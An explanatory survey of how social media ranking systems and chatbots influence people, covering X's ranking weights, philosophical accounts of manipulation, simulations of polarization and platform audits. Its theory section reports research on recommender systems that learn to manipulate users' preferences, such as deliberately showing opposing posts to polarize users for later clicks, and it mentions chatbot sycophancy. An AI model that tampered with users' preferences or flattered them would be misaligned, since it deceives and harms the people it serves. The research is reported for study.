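# How recommendation and persuasion systems affect beliefs, choices and identity today

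## How recommendation and persuasion systems work, and what counts as harm

A recommendation system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user, usually by predicting what that user will do. Such systems fill the feeds of platforms used by billions of people, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter). More recently, chatbots have made it possible for software to argue with people, advise them and flatter them in ordinary language. Researchers generally agree that both can influence people, but disagree about how much, in which direction, and whether the influence does harm.

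Amazon deployed the first widely known large recommendation system in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted such systems only in the 2010s, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Before that, users mostly saw what the accounts they followed had posted or reshared. A chronological feed still works roughly this way, with the newest posts first. In an algorithmic feed, a recommendation system chooses and orders the posts, and many may come from strangers. TikTok's feed is almost purely algorithmic, while most platforms mix the two approaches. Order matters even when every post comes from a followed account, because people rarely reach the bottom of the feed. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

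### How a feed ranks posts

A platform company may want advertising revenue, contented users or a healthy public debate, but it has no good way to tell how showing one post to one person at one moment will affect any of these. It can immediately record whether the person clicked, liked, replied, shared or kept watching. This recorded behaviour is called engagement. Nearly every large platform ranks posts mainly by how much engagement they are likely to produce, although this can differ from how much users value them. Companies define engagement differently, and the definition affects what spreads. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, and misleading thumbnails spread across the site. It then switched to expected viewing time.

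Of the large platforms, X is the most open about how its recommendation system works. It published a description of its ranking system in May 2026 and added the numerical settings in August, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which cites a TechCrunch report. The steps below follow the May description (X, 2026) unless another source is named.

**Gathering candidates.** Scoring every post for every user would take far too long, so the system first collects a few thousand candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others come from a retrieval model, which turns the user's history into a list of numbers (an embedding), does the same for each post, and picks the posts whose numbers match the user's most closely. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that contain muted words or come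 from muted accounts.

**Predicting actions.** For each remaining post, a second model estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it or follow its author. It also estimates the probability that the user will mark the post "not interested", mute or block the author, or report the post. According to Narayanan, most platforms' models work in much the same way, using data on how similar users behaved towards similar posts. Past behaviour is the main evidence, and platforms have a lot of it. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Individual predictions are still poor. Users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The systems are better at finding posts that will appeal to many people or to a particular niche.

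**Combining the predictions.** The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The sum runs over all the actions. Welcome actions have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of X's code, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5. For original posts between people who follow each other, X raised the reply weight to 20. To see how much the weights matter, suppose two of a user's friends have each posted something, and the model has made the invented predictions below.

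| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.15 + 0.05 = **0.20** | 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35 |
| Opinion on a local vote | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13 | 0.03 + 0.40 = **0.43** |

The photo ranks first when the reply weight is 5, the two posts tie at 12, and the opinion ranks first at 20. The user's tastes, the posts and the predictions stay the same, so the order changes only because an engineer changed the weight.

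The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of what other people have done. Some users therefore misread the weight of −234 for a report when they claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is usually tiny, and it would barely affect the score without a large weight. If the model predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance that the viewer would report the holiday photo, the photo's score would fall by 0.234, which is more than the 0.20 it had before.

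**Ordering and final filtering.** The system then adjusts the summed scores. By the same blogger's reading, a second post from one author keeps only 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, which stops a prolific account from filling the feed. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. The system selects the 50 highest-scoring posts, removes any that the platform's rules on spam or violence exclude, and shows about 35.

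Other platforms use the same general method with different signals. Facebook's 2018 formula, for example, was also a weighted sum of predicted interactions. Each platform's settings also change over time. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, relays 2023 weights in which a reply counted 54 times as much as a like, compared with ten times in the 2026 code. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on the releases, gives the weight on "not interested" as −43.2 in August 2026 and −55.72 in late November. Results from an experiment on X's feed in one period may therefore not hold in the next.

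Published code is also not enough to determine a system's effects. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023), Narayanan gave the example of paying subscribers, whose scores Twitter multiplied by two to four. Their audience might have grown by a smaller or larger factor, because users respond to what they see and the system learns from their responses. X has since released a small trained model that outsiders can run, but running it does not reproduce this feedback from real users.

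### How a chatbot differs

A recommendation system chooses among things that other people have made, while a chatbot writes its own messages. The two can use similar software. X adapted its ranking model from Grok-1, a language model that its sister company xAI had released. The ranking model outputs the probability that a user will like or reply to a post, while a chatbot's model outputs text one fragment at a time, each based on the conversation so far.

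This makes the chatbot's influence more like that of a salesman or a tutor. If a user objects that a policy would cost too much, the chatbot can address cost in its next message, and it can draw on what the user has just disclosed about their job, faith or worries. A post in a feed doesn't change in response to a reader's objections, however well the ranking system has matched it to that reader.

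A company or campaign that builds a chatbot on a language model can also give it standing instructions in plain language, often invisible to the user, to argue for a candidate or product. Different instructions can make the same model argue the opposite case. Developers can also train a model to persuade by having people or another model rate its arguments, then adjusting it towards those that changed minds. A chatbot with no such instructions can still shift opinions by giving advice, or through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and praise the user unduly.

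A feed has some advantages over a chatbot as a means of influence. It reaches people who never asked about a subject, a little at a time over years, whereas a chatbot usually needs someone to start a conversation and stay in it. Much of a feed's effect may also come from what it leaves out. Chatbots are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can keep the whole transcript and check each claim in it.

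### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is an attempt to change someone's belief, attitude or choice by communication. A doctor who explains why a patient should take a drug is persuading the patient. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, and philosophers dispute exactly where it begins. In *Manipulation*, Todd (2013) describes manipulation as a way of influencing behaviour, alongside coercion and rational persuasion, and asks why manipulation seems morally troubling when rational persuasion does not.

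The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a man, Irving, who has failed to convince Tonya to accept his plan by reasoning with her and is unwilling to force her. He might charm her, exaggerate the plan's advantages, make her feel guilty, or put her in a mood that makes the plan seem better than it is. Most people would call at least some of these tactics manipulative, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

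One view is that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. That fits the induced mood, but exaggeration works through Tonya's reasoning by giving it bad information. Defining manipulation as trickery covers exaggeration but fits guilt less well, since Irving may make Tonya feel guilty about something she really did. Other philosophers emphasize pressure that falls short of force, which covers guilt and nagging but not a lie told without pressure. A definition that includes every non-rational influence is too broad, because it would count dressing well for a job interview as manipulation.

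Philosophers also dispute whether manipulation requires intention, and this matters more for software. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) treats Robert Noggle's account as the most significant recent attempt. It requires an agent who intentionally leads another person's attitudes astray, so someone who spreads a rumour they know to be false manipulates people, but someone who spreads it in good faith does not. A feed ranker fits this account badly. It finds patterns in behavioural data, and Narayanan stresses that engineers build into it little human insight about what would hook a user. One could look for the intention in the company that set the weights, or drop the requirement and judge a system by how its influence works. *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022) examines whether manipulation by algorithmic systems differs from the human kind. A chatbot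 whose operator has told it to win by any means is an easier case, because the operator plainly has the intention.

### Harm to beliefs, choices and identity

Influence alone is not harm. Teachers, friends and newspapers influence people constantly, and a feed that leads someone to a good book or a chatbot that corrects a mistake about vaccines has helped them. Manipulation and harm are also distinct, since a man whose wife tricks him into seeing a doctor may be better off, and an honest adviser can do harm by being wrong.

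Influence harms **beliefs** when it makes them less accurate or less well-founded. For example, a person who accepts a true conclusion because of an invented statistic has an accurate belief with poor support, and may abandon it when the statistic is discredited. An experiment in which people move five points towards a tax policy shows influence, but to show harm it would also have to establish that they learned something false or changed their minds for bad reasons.

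Harm to **choices** occurs when people act against what they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who means to sleep at eleven but watches videos until two and regrets it has suffered a small harm, unlike someone who stays up just as late and is glad of it. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by hours of use, so they need other evidence, such as stated regret or the limits people set for themselves in advance. This test is least reliable when the system has changed what the person wants, which is called a preference shift. The person may then sincerely endorse a choice they would earlier have rejected, and it is unclear whether their earlier or later judgment should count.

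**Identity** is how people describe and value themselves, including the groups and labels they claim and what they think of their bodies and their worth. A teenager may find a name in her feed for an experience that had isolated her, and feel better understood. Another may come to despise her appearance after months of comparing it with edited photographs. Both girls' identities have changed, but only the second girl is clearly worse off. A change in identity is harmful if it lowers people's sense of their own worth or gives them a false picture of who they are.

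Political hostility is harder to classify. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which reports a large experiment on feeds, describes disagreement as a basic feature of democracy and not necessarily harmful. It identifies the problem as strong loyalty to one's own side combined with hostility to the other, which it links to intolerance, distrust and sometimes violence. It also acknowledges that some scholars find little evidence linking this combination to violence or to support for undemocratic norms.

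### How researchers measure effects

People who spend hours on an algorithmic feed differ from people who do not in age, politics, loneliness and much else. If they are also angrier, the feed may have made them so, or angry people may be drawn to the feed. Researchers can separate these explanations through **random assignment**, which means letting chance decide who gets which version of the feed. The groups then start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would plausibly produce must come from the difference in feeds. Stray and colleagues did this with a browser extension that altered what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned each participant to a control group, which kept the platforms' own ranking, or to one of five groups with a different ranking. The final sample was 9,386 people.

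Their main outcome was **affective polarization**, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political party and towards the opposing one. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 degrees and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. The alternative rankings narrowed the average gap by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with a rise of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that rise.

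Studies use different scales, so researchers convert effects into **standard deviations** to compare them. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers usually vary. When answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds lie within one standard deviation of the average, and an effect of 0.2 would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. Stray and colleagues combined the thermometers with questions about social distance into an index, which fell by 0.027 standard deviations. That would move a person in the middle past about one in a hundred people. The result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large if the rankings had no effect. Significance does not measure the size of an effect, and with thousands of participants even very small effects can be significant.

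People in experiments do not always stick with the treatment they are randomly assigned. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 users to switch to a chronological feed and half of them switch back the same day. Comparing only the other 500 with the control group would make the results unreliable, because those users may have been calmer or more conscientious to begin with. The **intention-to-treat effect** avoids this problem by averaging over everyone assigned to switch, whether or not they kept the new feed. If switching shifts an outcome by 0.10 standard deviations in those who stick with it and has no effect on the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.05 standard deviations. This measures the effect of offering or imposing the change, but understates the effect on someone who receives it.

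Stray and colleagues analysed only the 9,386 people, of the 17,095 who installed the extension, who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. Their estimate is therefore not an average over everyone who began, although they found no sign that dropping out differed between the groups. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones. The people around each participant had unchanged feeds, and posts were still written for an audience shaped by the platforms' own rankings. The researchers expect that polarization would fall further if a platform adopted such a ranking for all its users, but an experiment that changes feeds one person at a time cannot test that.

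## What theory and simulation predict

Theorists have proposed several ways that ranking by predicted engagement could harm people, most of which could occur even if the company does not want to exploit its users. These theories depend on assumptions about how people choose, how engineers train ranking systems or how opinions spread. Most of the support for them comes from mathematics and simulated users.

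### Impulse and reflection

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that sincerely wants to please its users, but infers what they want from what they do, to the host of a party. When a guest keeps eating crisps, the host refills the nearly empty bowl, although the guest was hoping that someone would take it away.

Their model splits each user into two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to the current item and, if the item appeals to it, moves straight on to the next. A reflective self thinks ahead and counts the time spent as a drawback, but it can end the session only when the impulsive self has lost interest. The model treats the reflective self's judgement as what the user really wants, so it formalizes the idea that people can make choices they would not endorse on reflection.

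In a simplified example, feed A is hard to put down. After each item the user continues with probability 0.9, so an average session lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 items. On reflection, the user considers each item worth slightly less than the time it took. Feed B has better items, but the user continues with probability only 0.5.

| Feed | Chance of continuing | Average items per session | Net value per item | Net value per session |
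|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10 | −0.1 | **−1** |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | +1 | **+2** |

A company that judges feeds by session length will choose feed A, which holds people five times as long and leaves them worse off.

The example leaves out one thing. In the full model the reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it never opens one that it expects to regret. This limits the harm but does not remove it. Let *v* be the average value of an item and *W* the value of whatever else the user could do in that time. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability *p*, which the paper calls moreishness. Then, for a user who opens the app:

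average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the term with *q* covers the items the user is glad to see, and the term with *p* covers those the user watches after having had enough. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the user wants two items on average and gains one unit from each. If the items become more moreish and nothing else changes, the results are as follows.

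| Moreishness (p) | Average session length | Average net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| Above 2/3 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies (how strongly content makes people want more), engagement peaks exactly where the user gains nothing from the visit. A company that made small changes and tracked session length would see it rise steadily until the user suddenly quit. The researchers connect this pattern with the heavy users who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

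Sessions also lengthen if *q* rises because the items are more worth seeing, and users then benefit. Session length alone does not show whether *p* or *q* has risen, and a well-meaning outsider who built a browser plug-in to re-rank posts by past behaviour would face the same difficulty. Moreishness and quality will often rise together. If the value of an item in the example grew from 2 towards 4 as *p* rose from 0 towards 1, users would do best at *p* = 0.5, and raising engagement up to that point would help them. Engagement would peak at about *p* = 0.84, where the net value would again be zero.

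The same error can arise wherever a program predicts people's behaviour as a substitute for their judgement. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) give the example of an algorithm that predicts the diagnoses radiologists make in the moment, when its designers wanted their considered opinions. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a similar error on X, where the feed wrongly counts outrage as interest.

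The model does not estimate how much real viewing is impulsive, and a platform cannot observe *p* directly. The model also assumes that users can accurately predict what a visit will be worth to them. If they are too optimistic, they may keep returning to a feed like A.

### Feedback loops

Platforms train their ranking models on records of how users responded to posts, but an earlier version of the ranking system chose most of those posts. The records therefore reflect the system's past decisions as well as the users' tastes.

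Suppose a new user likes football and gardening equally, and clicks on a tenth of the posts about either. The system shows ten posts on each, and by chance the user clicks on two about football and none about gardening. If the system always shows the topic with the higher click rate, it will now show only football, even though the user's tastes have not changed. Its estimate of the click rate for football will soon settle near the correct 10%, but its estimate for gardening will stay at zero because the user never sees another gardening post. Engineers can reduce this effect by having the system show some posts whose appeal is uncertain.

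A test on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, provides some evidence that feedback loops of this kind matter in a real system. *ConAlign* (2026) describes a training method meant to recover interests that biased training had suppressed. On a tenth of the platform's traffic, the method made recommendations more diverse and raised the number of daily users by 0.069%, with an uncertainty range of 0.01% to 0.13%. The gain is tiny, but according to the paper, most changes to mature systems barely move such figures. The result fits the feedback explanation, but also a simpler one, that users enjoy more variety.

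A feedback loop can also change who uses the platform. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a media outlet whose inflammatory stories attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. The remaining audience likes such stories, so the recommendation system appears to have improved even though nobody has changed their mind.

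In the more worrying version, the person also changes. After months of football posts, the user may come to care more about football and less about gardening, and the system will then learn from the changed taste. This version also assumes that exposure changes what people want or believe, which is sometimes true. Krueger and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen a false news story later found it more believable. It is hard to tell from click records whether the user has changed or the system's model of an unchanged user is merely inaccurate.

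### The incentive to change what users want

If exposure can change tastes, some changes will produce more engagement than others. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system designed to maximize clicks does best by making users' preferences more predictable. People with extreme political views are easier to predict, he wrote, so the system learns to make people more extreme. Russell presented this as already happening and listed the resurgence of fascism among its consequences.

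Training favours a feed for changing its users' preferences only if content can change those preferences, the new preferences lead to more clicks later, and training credits the system with those later clicks. Without that credit, a feed might still change its users, but training would not favour it for doing so.

Krueger and colleagues studied when training gives this credit. In one test, a learning program chose repeatedly between two actions, one of which subtracted half a point immediately but added a full point on the next turn. The researchers set the program to maximize only the current turn's reward, so it should never have chosen that action, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then added an outer loop that trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. A copy that had chosen the action on the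 previous turn now scored higher, so the outer loop tended to keep it. With large populations, the surviving programs often chose the action, although none was built to look ahead. One standard algorithm, Q-learning, did the same in three of five runs without any outer loop, even though the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards.

They then built a toy news site. Adding the outer loop made predictions accurate sooner and made users' interests drift faster and further. The simulation always raised users' interest in a topic after the site gave it the top position, so some drift was built in, and the experiment shows only that a change in training can amplify it. Companies do something comparable to the outer loop when they run several versions of a ranking system for weeks and keep the one whose users return most often. A version could win by making its users easier to please, even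 if nobody designed it to do that.

A system can also be designed to plan ahead. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over many steps. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) compared a recommender trained this way with one that optimized only for the next response. Their simulated users gradually adopted tastes that the feed could satisfy more easily, and users with certain tastes chose more predictably than others. The recommender that planned ahead drove users toward one such set of tastes and achieved an engagement score of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the other recommender.

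The researchers then scored the same choices by the tastes that users had at the start. The planning system scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. Users were highly engaged with things they would not have valued at the start. The short-sighted system pushed people in the same direction, but less strongly, so removing the incentive would not remove the effect. A third system planned ahead but lost points for moving users away from either their initial tastes or the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. It scored 6.21 by the initial tastes, but engagement was lower (5.28).

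*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated a system that recommended 30 posts one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user clicked on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Based on some research on polarization, the simulation strengthened partisan users' preference for their own side each time they saw a post from the other side. The system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out the user's political leaning. It then showed mostly opposing posts for a quarter of the session and posts from the user's own side for the remaining half.

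The strategy gives up some clicks early to get more later. If ten opposing posts raised the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.4 to 0.75, the simulation's upper limit, the user would click on about one of those ten and 15 of the next 20, for a total of about 16. If all 30 posts were left-wing, the user would click on about 12. The system recommended centrist posts to centrist users, whom opposing posts did not polarize.

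A much cruder strategy earned similar rewards by recommending sources at random for the first third of the session and then staying with the most successful one. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it alarming that training still consistently settled on the manipulative strategy. But the similar rewards also suggest that manipulation may bring little extra engagement, and a real system, with far noisier data, might never detect such a small advantage.

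The main doubt about Russell's claim is whether current systems change their users. zdgroff (2021) raises it in a forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, while accepting that a sufficiently sophisticated system would. zdgroff argues that changing people is hard, and that any benefit to the system might be negligible compared with the immediate gain from showing them what they already like. One reply suggests a simpler explanation, that feeds show extreme content because people click on it. If so, a system that counted only immediate clicks would show extreme posts even if they didn't affect anyone's later behaviour.

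Many deployed ranking systems score posts by predicting a user's immediate response, as X's published formula does. But some platforms have tried methods that account for later behaviour. Facebook has experimented with reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest system that learned to predict whether users would return to saved items within seven days. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, it raised clicks from these return visits by roughly 1%. Such a system gives weight to later behaviour, but predicting a return visit is very different from planning to change someone's politics.

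Carroll and colleagues say nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. They also acknowledge designing their simulation so that a planning system would act on its incentive.

### Effects on what people post

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking also changes what people post. They can see which messages spread, and many want an audience. Over time they write more of what the ranking system rewards, drawing attention away from those who do not adapt. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of US politicians, who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts attracted more attention.

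Clementson explains how findings about short-term persuasion can be mixed while the risk to the wider supply of information is serious: recommendation systems can change what people post, which affects even readers who don't use them. Suppose a local politician writes ten calm posts and ten angry ones one month, and the angry ones reach twice as many people. The next month, the politician writes five calm posts and fifteen angry ones. A follower with a chronological feed now sees more anger too, although no recommendation system chose those posts for her. If researchers compared her with a follower who had an algorithmic feed, they might find little difference, because both would be reading posts written to suit the algorithm.

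The argument depends on posters caring about reach and being able to tell what increases it. Professional politicians and influencers plausibly meet both conditions, but someone posting holiday photographs for friends may not. The change also need not be for the worse, since people would learn to write clear explanations if the system rewarded them. Clementson's article is a commentary that proposes the mechanism without estimating its size. To measure it, researchers would have to compare what people post under different ranking systems, ideally across whole platforms.

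### Simulations of segregation and polarization

In a simulation, researchers can track readers, posters and recommendations together, which is hard to do on a live platform. In most simulations, each person has an opinion between −1 and 1, and a rule determines how that opinion changes after the person sees a post. Under a common rule called bounded confidence, people move towards opinions close to their own and ignore the rest. For example, suppose someone at 0.2 ignores any post 0.45 or more away, and sees posts at 0.5, 0 and −0.6. She ignores the post at −0.6. The other two differ from her opinion by +0.3 and −0.2, an average of +0.05. If she moves half that distance, her new opinion is 0.225.

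Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, applied this rule to 500 simulated people who could also unfollow accounts they disagreed with and follow people whose recommended posts they agreed with. When the system recommended posts with similar opinions, people first sorted themselves into like-minded networks, and the groups' opinions moved apart only later. This delayed polarization but eventually made it stronger. When the system recommended posts by people with many of the same connections, opinions usually split before the network did. Reposting spread posts beyond the original poster's followers, but it strengthened the echo chambers by amplifying small differences of opinion. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms use different remedies at different stages.

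Such advice is only as reliable as the model's assumption about how opinions change. In *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, Araújo (2026) simulated the same kind of population under two rules. When opinions could only attract, the model gave the familiar result that a feed favouring similar opinions preserved echo chambers, while a neutral feed, which ignored opinions, brought people together. Araújo then let very distant opinions repel, so that people who saw a post far from their own view moved further away from it. The ranking of the feeds reversed, and the neutral feed produced the most extreme population.

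The difference comes from how often each feed shows people the other side. Suppose the population has split into two equal camps on opposite sides of zero, the neutral midpoint. Under the repulsion rule, the camps move apart at a speed proportional to the share of posts people see from the opposing camp. The first two columns of figures below follow from Araújo's formulas and settings. The last column gives the average distance from zero at the end of the full simulations, with a maximum of 1.

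| Feed | Posts from the other camp, camps at ±0.5 | Posts from the other camp, camps at ±1 | Final average extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Favours disagreement at a preferred distance | over 99% | under 0.01% | 0.95 |
| Favours similar opinions | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.79 |

The feed that promotes disagreement separates the camps fastest at first. The separation almost stops as they near the extremes, because opposing posts are then even further from the feed's preferred distance than posts from a person's own camp. The feed that favours similar opinions slows the separation because it keeps the camps from seeing each other. Whether a policy of showing people more opposing views would help or do harm therefore depends on which rule applies. Araújo describes the evidence for repulsion as mixed, since some studies of real social networks support it but controlled laboratory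 experiments find little sign of it.

Another approach replaces the numerical rule with a language model. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) simulates each user with a language model that has a stated opinion and degree of stubbornness. The model processes posts and outputs an updated opinion. A post's tone can therefore affect the result, whereas a numerical rule treats polite and aggressive posts alike if they take the same position. Polarization and extremity were higher on average with recommendations than without, by up to 0.12 (polarization here is the variance of opinions, which cannot exceed 1). The simulated users had no memory of earlier conversations and could not reply to or share posts. The rule for changing opinions is also harder to inspect because it is inside the language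 model, and a model instructed to act as a stubborn voter may not update its opinion as a real stubborn voter would.

None of these results shows that recommendation systems polarize real people. The simulated users change their opinions because a programmer or a language model gave them a way to, and the size of the change depends on settings that researchers mostly chose rather than measured in people. The simulations can expose hidden assumptions, as Araújo's reversal does for the idea that exposure to opposing views reduces polarization.

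Fitting a simulation to real data helps only with the parts that the data cover. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025) uses data from the social network Mastodon to set its model's values. When tested against another network, Bluesky, the model had errors of 4–6% in measures of network structure. These measures describe who is connected to whom, so the test provides little evidence about whether posts change anyone's beliefs. In the simulation, starting recommendations early rather than late changed the tightness of user clusters by about 10%, but the paper contradicts itself on which start produced tighter clusters. The difference shrank to 6% when the simulated population grew from 100 to 5,000, and Koley and Digrajkar describe their percentages as "illustrative trade-offs, not literal forecasts".

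## What recommendation systems show people: audits and platform records

An audit is a study of what a deployed system shows people. Auditors record what appears on the screen and compare it with a baseline, such as the chronological feed the same person would have seen. They do not need to know how the ranking works. Much of the disagreement between audits comes from the choice of baseline. Audits measure only exposure, so they can show that a feed contained more angry posts but not that readers became angrier.

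### Three ways to audit a feed

Researchers create and control **test accounts**, often with software that scrolls or watches videos automatically. If they make two accounts that differ only in the politicians they follow, any consistent difference between the feeds must come from the follows. But a test account doesn't have a real user's tastes. If it never likes or replies to anything, the ranking system has little data for personalizing the feed, which may not resemble any real person's.

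**Donated data** come from volunteers, who usually install a browser extension that copies their feed. These feeds reflect years of real behaviour, but the volunteers may not be typical users, and a desktop extension misses what they see on their phones.

**Platform records** cover millions of users and may include experiments that only the company could run. Outsiders can rarely check these records, and the company decides what its researchers may publish. Some internal findings have become public only through leaks and lawsuits.

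### What Facebook's and Twitter's own records showed

In an early large study of this kind, *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic examined 10.1 million US users who had stated their political leaning. They tracked which political news a user's friends shared, which of it the ranked feed then showed, and which of it the user clicked on. The study covered six months from July 2014 and 226,310 widely shared stories, according to Science News' *On Facebook, you control the slant of the news you choose*. On average, 23% of a user's friends had opposing political views.

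Bakshy and colleagues concluded that users' own choices did more than Facebook's ranking to limit their exposure to opposing views, though the ranking also removed some opposing material. The effects of choice and ranking partly overlap, because people click more on whatever the feed puts at the top. The study also dates from a period when a Facebook feed consisted largely of friends' posts. A feed full of strangers' videos depends much less on whom the user has befriended.

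When Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), several of whom worked for Twitter, used this group of nearly two million daily active accounts as their baseline in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. They counted how many people saw tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. An amplification of 0% means that a party's tweets reached the same share of users on both kinds of feed, and 100% means that they reached twice the share on ranked feeds as on chronological ones.

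Ranking amplified all the major parties, but in six of the seven countries it amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In the United Kingdom, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to the common belief that ranking favours extremes.

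Individual politicians' amplification had no significant association with their party, which is evidence against simple favouritism. Parties can still differ in amplification because politicians share audiences, and the overlap can be larger in one party than in another. Suppose that four politicians, two from each party, each reach 100 people on chronological feeds, with no overlap, and 200 people on ranked feeds. Each politician has an amplification of 100%. If party A's two politicians have 100 people in common on ranked feeds, their party's reach rises from 200 to 300, an amplification of 50%. If party B's two politicians have no one in common, their party's reach rises from 200 to 400, an amplification of 100%.

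The results for American news were weaker and depended on which organization rated the outlets. With AllSides ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the right marginally more than the left. With Ad Fontes ratings, the main difference was that the partisan left gained less than other groups. Huszár and colleagues could not explain why the right did better, though they suggest that parties may use Twitter differently. They also think their figures understate the effect of ranking, because people with chronological feeds still saw posts that users with ranked feeds had shared.

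### Separating YouTube's algorithm from the viewer's taste

Critics in the late 2010s argued that YouTube led viewers step by step to extreme videos. A record of someone watching increasingly extreme videos cannot show whether YouTube caused the change, because the viewer may have wanted those videos anyway.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared pairs of test accounts to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from users' own choices. They gave both accounts in a pair the same real person's viewing history, taken from data collected by the ratings company Nielsen, and had them watch each video for half as long as that person had. One account then watched the videos the person chose next, while the other followed YouTube's recommendations. The researchers used more than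 150 Google accounts and cleared their histories between runs.

In one YouTube audit, recommendations tended to move partisan viewers towards the centre. Another, by Haroon and colleagues, trained test accounts to represent five political positions and found that the site consistently recommended videos matching each account's politics. These findings are compatible. Suppose 60% of the videos a right-wing viewer chooses are partisan, compared with 40% of those YouTube recommends to that viewer and 10% of those it recommends to a new user. YouTube has adapted to the viewer's politics, but following its recommendations would still make their viewing less partisan.

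The paired design cannot detect a slow change in taste, because both accounts start with a history that earlier recommendations may have helped to form.

### Anger, strangers and values on X

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets from the algorithmic feed and the first ten from the chronological feed of each of 806 US users in February 2023. The users saw these tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

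The table gives the difference between the algorithmic and chronological feeds in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

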